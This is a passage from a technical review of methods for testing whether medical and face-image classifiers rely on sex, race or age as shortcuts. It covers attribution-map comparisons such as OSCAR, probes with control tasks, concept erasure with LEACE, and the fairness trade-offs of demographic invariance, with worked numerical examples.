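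The team concluded from the maps that gender classifiers trained on celebrity photographs rely on eye make-up. A map can show that covering the eyes affects the prediction, but showing that make-up is the reason requires comparing similar faces with and without it. In the edited photographs described earlier, make-up had only a slight effect on FairFace, which was trained on other pictures, so the finding may be specific to celebrities. The standard face also leaves out most of the hair, which affected FairFace more than make-up did.

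### Scores for named regions

FaceX replaces the standard face with 19 named regions and accessories, such as the hair, the upper lip and glasses. For each photograph it adds up the Grad-CAM values inside a region and divides by the region's area, so that hair doesn't outscore lips merely by being larger. It then averages over the photographs that contain the region:

score of region r = average of (sum of map values in r / number of pixels in r)

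Suppose the mouth scores 0.9 in three photographs and 0.1 in three others, while the hair always scores 0.4. The mouth ranks first with an average of 0.5, although the hair scores higher in half of the single maps.

Small regions need sharper maps than Grad-CAM usually gives. On a ResNet, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph yields a map of only 7 × 7 cells, each larger than many of the regions. Sarridis and colleagues therefore recommend enlarging the test photographs, for example to 512 × 512 pixels, which yields 16 × 16 cells, but the network then receives faces at a scale it may not have been trained on.

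A high score for the lips still doesn't show which feature of them the classifier uses, so FaceX also displays the image patches with the highest map values in each region. If the lip patches all show lipstick, lipstick is an obvious candidate. But if nearly all women in the photographs wear lipstick, a classifier that relied on the shape of women's lips would produce much the same display. Testing the classifier on photographs of women without lipstick would distinguish the two explanations.

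### From heatmap to measurement in the retina

Nobody can recognise the feature a retinal sex predictor uses by looking at image patches, so researchers have to measure candidate features. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network to predict sex and used its heatmaps to form hypotheses about the vessels and the optic disc. They tested many measurements on 100 images that the network had not been trained on, then retested the promising ones on 400 more. Retesting on new images matters because, when many measurements are tested, some will differ between men and women by chance.

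The second test confirmed that the area around the optic disc is darker in men and that men's retinal vessels have more branches and a greater total length. The differences were only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements are normally distributed, a difference of 0.3 gives an AUC of only 0.58 for predicting sex from that measurement alone. Neural networks predict sex far more accurately, so they must combine many such cues or use different ones.

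The heatmaps suggested where the network's evidence was, and the measurements showed that the images of men and women differ in certain properties. Together, these results don't establish that the network relies on those properties. Only a test that matches the images on those properties, or edits the properties in the images, could show that.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that diabetic eye disease takes a different course in women and men, but does not go on to test this hypothesis. It is based on heatmaps that emphasised the macula, the central part of the retina, in women and the optic disc and large vessels in men. The heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation and so has the same problem with edges. Counting the lesions in each area would be a more direct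 test.

### Comparing the rankings of brain regions

The retinal studies examined models trained to predict demographics. To study a model trained for another task, researchers can train a demographic predictor on the same kind of image and check whether the two models' maps agree. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) did this with brain MRI scans, first training a ResNet50 and a Swin transformer to predict sex and race from three collections. Both models did well, although performance was less consistent for the few Black participants.

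They then trained the same architectures to detect Alzheimer's disease, once on baseline data and once on data in which the disease was strongly linked to sex or race. The link was reversed in the test data. Performance dropped, mostly for the combinations of disease and group that were rare in training, which would be expected if the models relied on sex or race.

Single heatmaps showed no clear common pattern. The team therefore aligned the scans with an atlas of the brain, ranked the atlas regions by their average Grad-CAM value in each scan, and averaged the ranks over all scans. They subtracted the baseline model's ranks from those of the biased model and from those of the demographic predictor, and correlated the two differences:

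| Training data | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed by sex, first version | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Skewed by sex, second version | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Skewed by race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations are inflated because both differences subtract the same ranking. If three rankings have the same spread and are all equally similar to one another, subtracting one from each of the other two gives differences that correlate at 0.5, even if the biased model has no special similarity to the demographic predictor. Three results remained significant in a permutation test that accounted for this: the first sex dataset for both models, and race for the transformer. The race result hardly supports a shortcut, since its correlation of 0.08 is far below 0.5.

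The transformer's maps were also less stable. When the researchers kept only the most highlighted patches of a scan and added others at random, the ResNet's prediction stayed the same about 95% of the time and the transformer's 79%. They showed brain maps only for the ResNet.

### OSCAR, step by step

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's next method, OSCAR. It replaces subtraction with a partial correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree beyond what a third can explain. OSCAR requires three models. The audited model is the task model suspected of shortcut learning. The balanced model does the same task but was trained on data where the label and the sensitive attribute are roughly unrelated. The attribute model is a demographic predictor trained on the balanced images.

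All three models process the same test images. OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions and ranks them from most to least important. A model's profile lists each region's median rank across all images. Ranking before taking the median prevents a few images with extreme values from dominating the profile.

Here is an example with invented ranks. The audited model classifies hair as blond or not blond, and the sensitive attribute is gender:

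| Region | Balanced model | Audited model | Attribute model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Forehead | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Mouth | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |

OSCAR first fits a straight line to predict the audited model's ranks from the balanced model's. The slope is 0.1, so the predicted rank of the mouth is 3 + 0.1 × (4 − 3) = 3.1. The actual rank is 1, so the residual is −2.1. For the attribute model, the slope is zero, so the predicted rank is 3 everywhere and the mouth's residual is −2. The mouth's contribution is the product of the two residuals, 4.2.

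The contributions add up to 9.0. Dividing this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared residuals, √(9.9 × 10), gives a partial correlation of 0.90. An audited model that ranked hair first, then eyes, forehead, mouth and background, would have a partial correlation of 0.23. The published version standardises the residuals and rescales the contributions, which keeps their proportions the same.

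The background makes the second largest contribution even though it ranks last in all three models. Its contribution is positive because it ranks lower in both the audited and attribute models than the balanced model's ranks predict. A bright region in a contribution map can therefore be one that neither of these two models uses.

### Results on faces, chests and brains

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks: blond hair in CelebA photographs with gender as the attribute, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert with sex, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with sex. The biased training sets were extreme. In CelebA, 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men without blond hair stood against 25 blond men and 25 women without blond hair. The Alzheimer's set had scans from only four healthy men and two women with the disease. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations were:

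| Task | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair and gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid and sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease and sex | 0.89 | – |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the image. To check that the correlation responds to the shortcut, the team added more of the rare combinations, up to 40% of the training set in the two-dimensional tasks. The lowest accuracy of any group rose and the partial correlation fell, as expected if the model relied less on the attribute. The pattern was similar for a vision transformer with AttnLRP maps.

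Zero is not the right value to compare these correlations with. If any two of the three profiles have a correlation of r, the partial correlation is

(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r)

For r = 0.8 the formula gives 0.44. Three models could reach this value merely because their maps all tend to highlight the centre of the image. The formula never gives more than 0.5, so equal similarity cannot explain the correlations in the table. But it could explain a moderate value in an audit, and such a value would probably be significant under the team's permutation test. The test also shuffles regions as if they were independent, although neighbouring regions in an enlarged Grad-CAM map share much of their content.

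A more direct test changed the model's features at the last step before classification, weakening those in regions aligned with the attribute model and strengthening those in regions aligned with the balanced model. On CelebA, this raised the lowest group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% for the ResNet50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for the InceptionV3. With randomly shifted maps, the lowest group accuracy averaged 21.1% and 27.1%, respectively. On chest X-rays, the effect was small for the ResNet50 (25.9% to 30.3%) and slightly negative for the InceptionV3. The location of the change clearly mattered for hair colour, though part of the gain may have come from strengthening hair features rather than weakening a gender cue.

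### Local or diffuse?

As the training data became more balanced, the partial correlation turned negative on CelebA but mostly just fell towards zero on chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues interpret the CelebA result as a sign of local cues, because a model that stops using the mouth and chin and uses the hair instead moves away from the attribute model in specific places. They interpret the X-ray result as a sign of diffuse cues, perhaps the shadow of breast tissue. The contribution maps fit this interpretation, as they concentrate on the lower face in CelebA and are widely scattered in the X-rays.

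They also give reasons for doubt. Fluid doesn't always collect in the same place, so a map averaged over many X-rays would be scattered even if the model relied on a local cue in each one. With InceptionV3, the correlation on X-rays did become slightly negative, and its map suggested a cue in one corner.

OSCAR cannot detect a perfectly uniform cue. If a change in exposure adds the same amount to every region's score, the order of the regions stays the same, and so do the profiles and the correlations. A "diffuse" result from OSCAR can therefore only mean a cue that is widespread but uneven, as breast shadow might be.

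### Grouping the maps instead of averaging them

A model may rely on different cues in different images, which averaging the relevance maps hides. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore downsizes many relevance maps and sorts them into clusters. A person then looks through the clusters for one that suggests a shortcut, such as a group of maps that all highlight the same corner. Sarridis and colleagues object that clustering leaves the user with many explanations instead of one, but this is a drawback only if one explanation is enough.

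*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with OSCAR's three models. The method computes the partial correlation and its regional contributions separately for each image, along with a task map that shows where the audited and balanced models agree beyond what the attribute model explains. A factorisation method then describes each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, each with a shortcut map and a task map.

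The tests used a ResNet50 with LRP and a Base vision transformer with AttnLRP on five datasets. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains composite pictures in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land, so the background is a planted shortcut. In the transformer's overall map for this dataset, the top tenth of shortcut regions overlapped the bird by 7.9%, compared with 13.4% for an even map. The top tenth of task regions overlapped it by 57.5%. The method therefore separated bird from background fairly well on a dataset where the shortcut was already known.

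The groups also helped to find errors. The team estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and ranked the other half by these rates. For the transformer, the fifth ranked most likely to be wrong contained 64% of the errors on CelebA and 57% on chest X-rays. Ranking images by how little the audited model agreed with the balanced one did slightly better (65% and 61%), while ranking them by agreement with the attribute model did much worse (37% and 28%). Errors were easier to predict from missing task evidence than from apparent shortcut evidence. Anyone who has trained a balanced model could also look for images on which the two models' *predictions* differ, which requires no maps.

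### Masking the indicated regions

If the shortcut maps show what drives a model's bias, masking those regions should reduce the bias. Achara and colleagues measured bias as the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and attribute. They divided each image into 256 cells and masked 32. The table shows the gap in percentage points, with cells chosen from the group maps:

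| Model and task | No mask | Shortcut cells | Task cells | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, blond hair | 27.6 | 28.8 | 69.8 | 38.5 |
| Transformer, blond hair | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| ResNet50, fluid | 41.4 | 35.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 |
| Transformer, fluid | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |

Masking task cells also lowered overall accuracy, by 4 to 12.5 points, which is good evidence that the models need those regions. The evidence for the shortcut cells is weaker. Masking them narrowed the gap for fluid but not for hair colour, and even for fluid, random masks had the same effect on the ResNet50. Only the transformer on chest X-rays shows the expected pattern, and choosing the cells from each image's own map instead widened the gap there by 3.2 points.

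On Waterbirds, where the background was known to be the shortcut, masking the indicated cells widened the gap by 0.9 to 7.4 points. Only an eighth of the image was masked, so most of the background was still visible and the model could still rely on it. The team's own reason for calling the masking tests inconclusive is that the masked images differed from the training images.

The team thinks the small changes in accuracy after masking shortcut cells support the idea that those cells contain cues the task doesn't require. But accuracy would also change little if the model ignored the masked cells. Some of the selected cells may be ones it ignores, because the method counts regions that both models rank unexpectedly low as positive contributions. When the team mapped these regions separately from those that both models rank unexpectedly high, recognisable features such as faces and breast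 shadows appeared mainly in the maps of high-ranked regions. The other maps were mostly diffuse or concentrated at borders.

Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network gave a clearer result for chest X-rays. In the transformer, the team scaled down the value vectors of patch tokens in these regions in all 12 layers. This narrowed the gap on chest X-rays by 12.7 points with each image's own map, compared with 0.0 for shuffled maps. A similar change inside the ResNet50 had no effect on the gap. On hair colour, the transformer's gap narrowed by 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1 between training runs. The transformer's bias on chest X-rays therefore seems to depend on information that passes through the regions the maps indicate.

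### Same region, different feature

Even when the maps highlight the right location, two models can rely on different features there. The gradient maps for the "big nose" and "pointy nose" classifiers, for example, all highlighted the nose. In the invented example, suppose the attribute model, which predicts gender, ranks the mouth first because of lipstick, while the audited model, which predicts hair colour, ranks it first because the blond people in its training photographs happened to smile more. The ranks are unchanged, so OSCAR still gives a partial correlation of 0.90, even though removing the lipstick would change only the gender prediction.

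Comparing against the balanced model removes agreement that an ordinary model for the task would also show, but it does not prevent this mistake, because the audited model may differ from the balanced one for reasons unrelated to gender. In the experiments, the training sets were designed to differ mainly in how the label and the attribute were linked, so a gender cue was the most likely cause of the difference in maps. An existing hospital model may also have been trained on images from other scanners, on other age groups or on more data, and any of these could shift its attention to a region that a sex predictor happens to use.

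The opposite error can occur when the same cue is available in many places. Networks were able to predict race from almost any ninth of a chest X-ray, so a disease detector could use racial information from the shoulders while the attribute model uses it from the upper lungs. The two models would then rank regions differently, and the partial correlation could be low even though both rely on the same kind of information.

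Comparing maps also takes more work than necessary to find out whether a bias exists. OSCAR needs attribute labels and a balanced training set, and anyone who has labels for a balanced test set can measure accuracy in each group directly. The maps add a list of places to investigate. For a gender classifier suspected of relying on lipstick, a lipstick detector could serve as the attribute model. If the mouth then made the largest contribution, the next step would be to change only the lipstick.

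## If a probe can read sex or race from a model's features, does the model use them?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict an attribute. It can detect exposure or texture as easily as a metal tag, whereas attribution maps handle diffuse cues badly because they show only locations. For a task model, the attribute to probe for is sex, race or age. For a demographic predictor, which already outputs such an attribute, it is a suspected cue such as lighting or hair length.

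A successful probe is evidence of encoding, not of reliance, and even the claim about encoding requires several controls.

### Training a probe

Researchers run every image through the frozen model, store the vector h from one layer and fit a classifier to it. For sex, the usual linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where p is the predicted probability of "female". Training changes only the weights w and the constant b. The researchers then score the probe on new people and repeat the procedure for other layers, which shows how well a probe can read the attribute at each depth.

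Probing a vision transformer also requires choosing which token to probe. The class token takes in little information from the patches in the first half of the network, so a probe on it may fail at an early layer even if the patch tokens already encode the attribute. Averaging the patch tokens avoids this problem but dilutes local cues. If a necklace shifts one of 196 patch tokens by 5 units, the average moves by about 0.03. Training a probe on single patch tokens preserves such a cue but requires many more probes.

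A probe can predict sex accurately from a feature that the classifier does not use. In the one-layer model with face, hair and background patches, the second coordinate of the class token encodes the lighting. Suppose that bright lighting goes with the label "female" and dark lighting with "male" in 90% of the images. A probe for sex that receives only this coordinate is then right 90% of the time, yet setting the coordinate to zero leaves the classifier's logit unchanged at 1.5.

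### Random labels and matched groups

A large enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the features it receives. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activations, then trained the same probes on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. Only memorising the words could solve the control task. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

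| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

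The control task needs adapting for images. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag and apply it to new sentences. Photographs don't recur, so if each had its own random label, a probe of any size would score at chance on new ones. Researchers could instead give each patient a random label and test the probe on other X-rays of the same patients. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individuals, which is one reason to use different patients in the training and test sets.

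A second version of the control suits shortcuts better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes language-model probes trained on labels that partly depended on a state's position in the text. Its control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that merely detects position does equally well on the shuffled labels. In the lighting example, this means shuffling the sex labels among the bright photographs and, separately, among the dark ones. Because the probe reads only lighting, it would still be right 90% of the time, and its selectivity would be zero.

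*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random labels as a baseline because they can produce a trivial task, unlike natural language, that a pure memoriser solves best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises complicated probes directly, without a separate random-label task.

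Researchers also need to match a probe's test groups on traits other than the one it predicts. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and white patients, so a race probe could get part of its score by detecting age unless researchers test it on patients of similar age.

Glocker and colleagues used such matching to test whether a disease model really treated racial groups differently. Their DenseNet-121 had a target false-positive rate of 20% for "no finding", but its rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points higher in CheXpert and 5 points higher in MIMIC-CXR. After they resampled the test sets to balance race, age and disease rates, the false-positive rates came close to 20% for every group. However, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients. The first disparity probably came from the makeup of the test sets,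 but the second needs another explanation, which may not involve the model recognising race.

### Comparing a disease model with a generic one

To find out how much of a probe's score comes from training on disease, Glocker and colleagues fitted the same kind of race probe to four versions of the DenseNet-121. Two had learned to detect disease, one had learned only to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, and one had random weights. On CheXpert, the AUCs were:

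| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet model | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The race probe worked as well on the ImageNet model's features as on those of the disease models, even though the ImageNet model had never trained on X-rays. Much of the signal remained even with random weights. For sex, the AUC exceeded 0.90 with the ImageNet model and with both disease models, one of which had trained only on men. An attribute that is plainly present in the pixels tends to survive many transformations, so reading it from a disease model's features doesn't show that the model learned to extract it.

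The comparison also doesn't show that the disease model ignores race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* takes the similarity to the ImageNet baseline as a sign that racial shortcut learning was minor, if it occurred at all. But a disease classifier could put a large weight on race-related features that the network had already learned from ImageNet. Its diagnoses would then depend on race even though the probe's score stayed the same.

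Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of probes on the disease-only model, but it detected disease about equally well. The disease-only model had therefore kept only part of the racial information that a network can extract, and adding more did not improve disease detection. They acknowledge that a model that already used race might not have improved either, but one would expect its features to encode race about as strongly as the joint model's.

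They also plotted the model's features along the directions in which the features varied most. In the joint model, sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. They took this as a hint that the model handles the attributes separately, but the method always produces perpendicular directions, so some of the separation comes from the method itself. In the ordinary disease model, the plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race, while younger patients clustered with "no finding". Statistical tests did find some associations with race, including a shift in the output for fluid in Black patients, but neither the plots nor the tests establish whether the model relied on race.

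A later experiment on another DenseNet-121 suggests that reducing the encoding need not reduce the disparity. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* compares disease models trained on full X-rays, on X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and on X-rays with everything outside the lungs masked. All trained on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the results were:

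| Images | Race probe, AUC | Disease, AUC | Average difference in disease AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking gave the lowest probe score for race but also the largest disparity. The differences between the disparities are small, and on the MIMIC-CXR test images all three race probes scored about the same (0.63 to 0.64). Cropping still looks useful because it barely reduced diagnostic accuracy, but anyone choosing by probe score alone would have picked masking.

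### Demographic encoding in foundation models

To measure how strongly BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO encode demographic attributes, Askari and Golnari averaged the frozen features of each patient's X-rays and fitted linear probes with five-fold cross-validation, so that every patient's score came from a probe fitted to other patients. On CheXpert, the average AUCs were:

| Model | Pretraining | Age group | Race | Sex |
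|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and captions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Like the ImageNet network in Glocker and colleagues' study, DINOv2 serves as a comparison model without specialised medical training. It comes within two points of RAD-DINO, which has such training, on race and sex, and it surpasses the biomedical model BiomedCLIP on all three attributes. RAD-DINO's figures may also be somewhat high because its pretraining included CheXpert.

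Askari and Golnari also tested whether encoding is related to what they call patient vulnerability, a privacy leak in which an attacker can tell from a model's outputs that a given patient was in the training data. They trained 200 small classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained with and without that patient. How strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics was almost unrelated to the leak, and on CheXpert all 72 associations were statistically equivalent to zero. This result is not evidence about shortcuts, because a diagnosis can depend on sex without revealing who was in the training set.

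### When the features and the output disagree

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can give an answer that differs from the one its features indicate. It turns an image into patch-like tokens and passes them through the layers of a language model together with the text. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, traced gender through four such models. For 15 occupations, they generated pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible, and asked each model to guess "male" or "female".

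Their main measure needs no training. At each layer, they mapped every image token into the space of the model's word vectors, found the 20 nearest entries in a balanced list of gendered words, and counted each female word as +1 and each male word as −1. An image's score was the average over the most strongly gendered 5% of its tokens. As a check, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 200 images with visible gender, which reached 97% accuracy at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous pictures, the probe's predictions correlated with the untrained score at only 0.52, so the two measures agree in part.

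For hairdressers, the score leaned female in the middle layers, yet the four models labelled 88 to 97% of the pictures "male". Florists showed the same mismatch, as did preschool teachers, though less consistently. Scores for male-dominated jobs stayed male in all layers, while female scores rose towards the middle layers and fell near the end. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses the female signal.

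The part of this decline that occurs in the last layer cannot explain the answer, because the model produces its answer from a text token that draws on the image tokens before that layer updates them. The scores also depend on the mapping into word space, which the researchers did not test separately. Still, the mismatch is a clear reason not to predict a model's answer from what a probe finds in one layer.

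### Erasing what the probe reads

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model relies on a property by removing it from the activations, running the rest of the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. For properties such as part of speech in the language model BERT, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task performance depended on it.

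There are two common ways to remove a property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, scales its weight vector w to length one and deletes that direction from every activation:

h ← h − (h · w) w

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until no linear probe can recover the attribute. LEACE, a later method, does the removal in one calculation. As Askari and Golnari note, it guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute on the data used to fit LEACE.

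If researchers erase information about sex from a vision transformer's class token at layer 6, attention can copy it back from the patch tokens at layer 7. To prevent this, they have to erase it from all tokens in several layers, or from the class token just before the classifier. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful control because any large change to the activations may disturb the output.

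Marin-Llobet and colleagues tried a simple version on Qwen2-VL, one of their four models. They took the difference between the average vectors of female and male words and deleted this direction from all image tokens at layer 16. With 20 pictures per occupation, the share of "female" answers changed as follows:

| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
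| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

This result is better evidence of reliance than any probe score, at least for nurses, where the net change was seven answers. For librarians it was only two. The test left in place any image information that had reached the text tokens in earlier layers, so it may understate the effect. In the opposite test, the researchers added a "female" direction derived from photographs. This changed "male" answers to "female", while adding a random vector of the same length did not.

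### What erasure did to a diagnosis

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO features of chest X-rays. They then repeated the whole audit on the resulting features, including training the classifiers. This shows how a new classifier behaves without the attributes, whereas amnesic probing tests whether an existing classifier relied on them.

They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls sick patients healthy, and compared each group with the largest group of the same attribute. With a small neural network as the classifier, the gaps were:

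| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The gaps for younger patients shrank, while the AUC for disease fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The original classifiers had probably used youth as a sign of health. For patients aged 80 and over, however, erasure moved the BiomedCLIP gap from −0.027 to +0.035, turning a small advantage into a small disadvantage. The change for Black patients could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. All the intervals are based on only three training runs.

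Sex gaps were close to zero before and after erasure with LEACE, but this is little evidence about whether the model uses sex, because the erasure hardly removed that information from the features. On RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 after LEACE, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.994.

Features can still reveal sex after linear erasure with LEACE. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for men and is −1 or +1 equally often for women. Both groups have the same average, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged, but its absolute value identifies every woman. A classifier with a hidden layer can compute the absolute value. The classifiers in the fairness test had hidden layers, so in principle they could still use almost all the information about sex in the original features. An output may therefore stay the same after linear erasure because the attribute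 survived in a nonlinear form.

### Damage to related features

The opposite error occurs when erasure removes something the model legitimately needs. Suppose a task model's features have two coordinates. The first is +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a healthy one, and the second is +1 for men and −1 for women. The logit is twice the first coordinate, so the model doesn't use sex.

Now let 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the disease, with equally many men and women. The first coordinate then averages +0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. To defeat every linear probe for sex, LEACE has to give both groups the same average vector. It therefore sets the second coordinate to zero, but it also lowers the first by 0.6 for men and raises it by 0.6 for women:

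| Patient | First coordinate, before | After | Probability of disease, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the disease | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Woman with the disease | 1 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Healthy man | −1 | −1.6 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

All four predictions change although the model never relied on sex, so the change does not prove reliance. The random-direction control would probably not reveal this, because a random direction in a large model rarely lines up with the disease feature. Unlike the original, the erased model also treats the sexes differently.

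Comparing men and women with the same diagnosis avoids the problem. Sick men and sick women both have a first coordinate of 1, and healthy men and women both have −1, so only the second coordinate has to be removed and the predictions don't change.

### Is a model without demographic features fairer?

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) develop this distinction into a general argument. Marginal invariance requires the features to have the same distribution in every group, which is a stronger requirement than making linear probes fail. Class-conditional invariance requires the distributions to match only among people with the same true label.

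Under marginal invariance, the model must give positive predictions equally often in each group, because predictions depend only on the features. If the disease is more common in one group, some predictions then have to be wrong. For disease rates π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With rates of 80% and 20%, the two error rates add up to at least 60%. Class-conditional invariance does not impose this minimum and guarantees equal error rates, but it can erase real differences between patients with the same label. If one group tends to have a more severe form of the disease, the features may no longer distinguish severe from mild cases well.

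Their experiments with tabular data agree with the theory. On a Dutch dataset from which they had removed half the positive cases in one group, marginal invariance lowered the best probe's AUC from 0.77 to 0.52. It also lowered the AUC for the actual task from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. On CheXpert, after removing half the women with the disease, the results were less clear-cut:

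| Disease and measure | Ordinary training | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs: best sex probe | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fluid in the lungs: gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Fluid in the lungs: gap in correct positive reports | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Enlarged heart: best sex probe | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged heart: gap in error rates | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
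| Enlarged heart: gap in correct positive reports | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The sexes came to differ more in the share of positive reports that were correct and in the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, but their error rates became more equal, even with marginal invariance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because the removal was incomplete, and a probe could still predict sex from their own X-ray features better than chance. They recommend keeping as little demographic encoding as accurate and fair prediction allows, rather than none. By that standard, a successful probe for sex does not by itself show that a model is defective, since a model that distinguishes the sick from the healthy will often encode some information about sex.

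### Shortcut testing

In their shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues trained many versions of a convolutional fluid detector, each with a second output for age. Training pushed the layers shared by both outputs to encode age more strongly in some versions and less strongly in others. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the detector is probably using age as a shortcut. This test does not require choosing a target level for the encoding.

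Suppose a probe predicts patients' ages from the features of three versions of a model. Its average errors are 12, 10 and 8 years, and the versions' fairness gaps are 2, 6 and 10 points. The gap grows by four points each time the error falls by two years, which would suggest that the model uses age as a shortcut. If the gaps were 6, 5 and 6 points, how well the features encode age would appear to make no difference to fairness, and the gaps would need another explanation, such as worse images of older patients.

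This test gives stronger evidence than a single probe score because it measures the harm directly. But pushing age out of the shared layers, like erasure, can damage disease features that correlate with age, so evaluators need to check accuracy as well as fairness. The results also apply to a training method rather than to one finished model, and the test requires training many versions. That would take a lot of compute for a large vision transformer, though the same idea could be applied to small networks on top of frozen features.

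### When a probe finds nothing

A probe at chance level may simply have had too little data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how much data a linear probe needs, and tested the theory on six language models. They assume that a fraction α of the inputs carries a sign of the attribute and the rest carries none. If s is the distance between the two groups among the inputs with the sign, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible AUC is

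α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If every image contains a cue for sex with s = 2, a probe can reach an AUC of 0.92. The limit falls to 0.65 if 30% of the images contain the cue, and to 0.55 if 10% do. By Hai and Li's approximation, an 80% chance of detecting the cue when it appears in 10% of images, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 650 test images. A study with 100 images would be too small to detect the cue that reliably unless it appeared in about a quarter of them, so a null result would not rule out a rarer cue.

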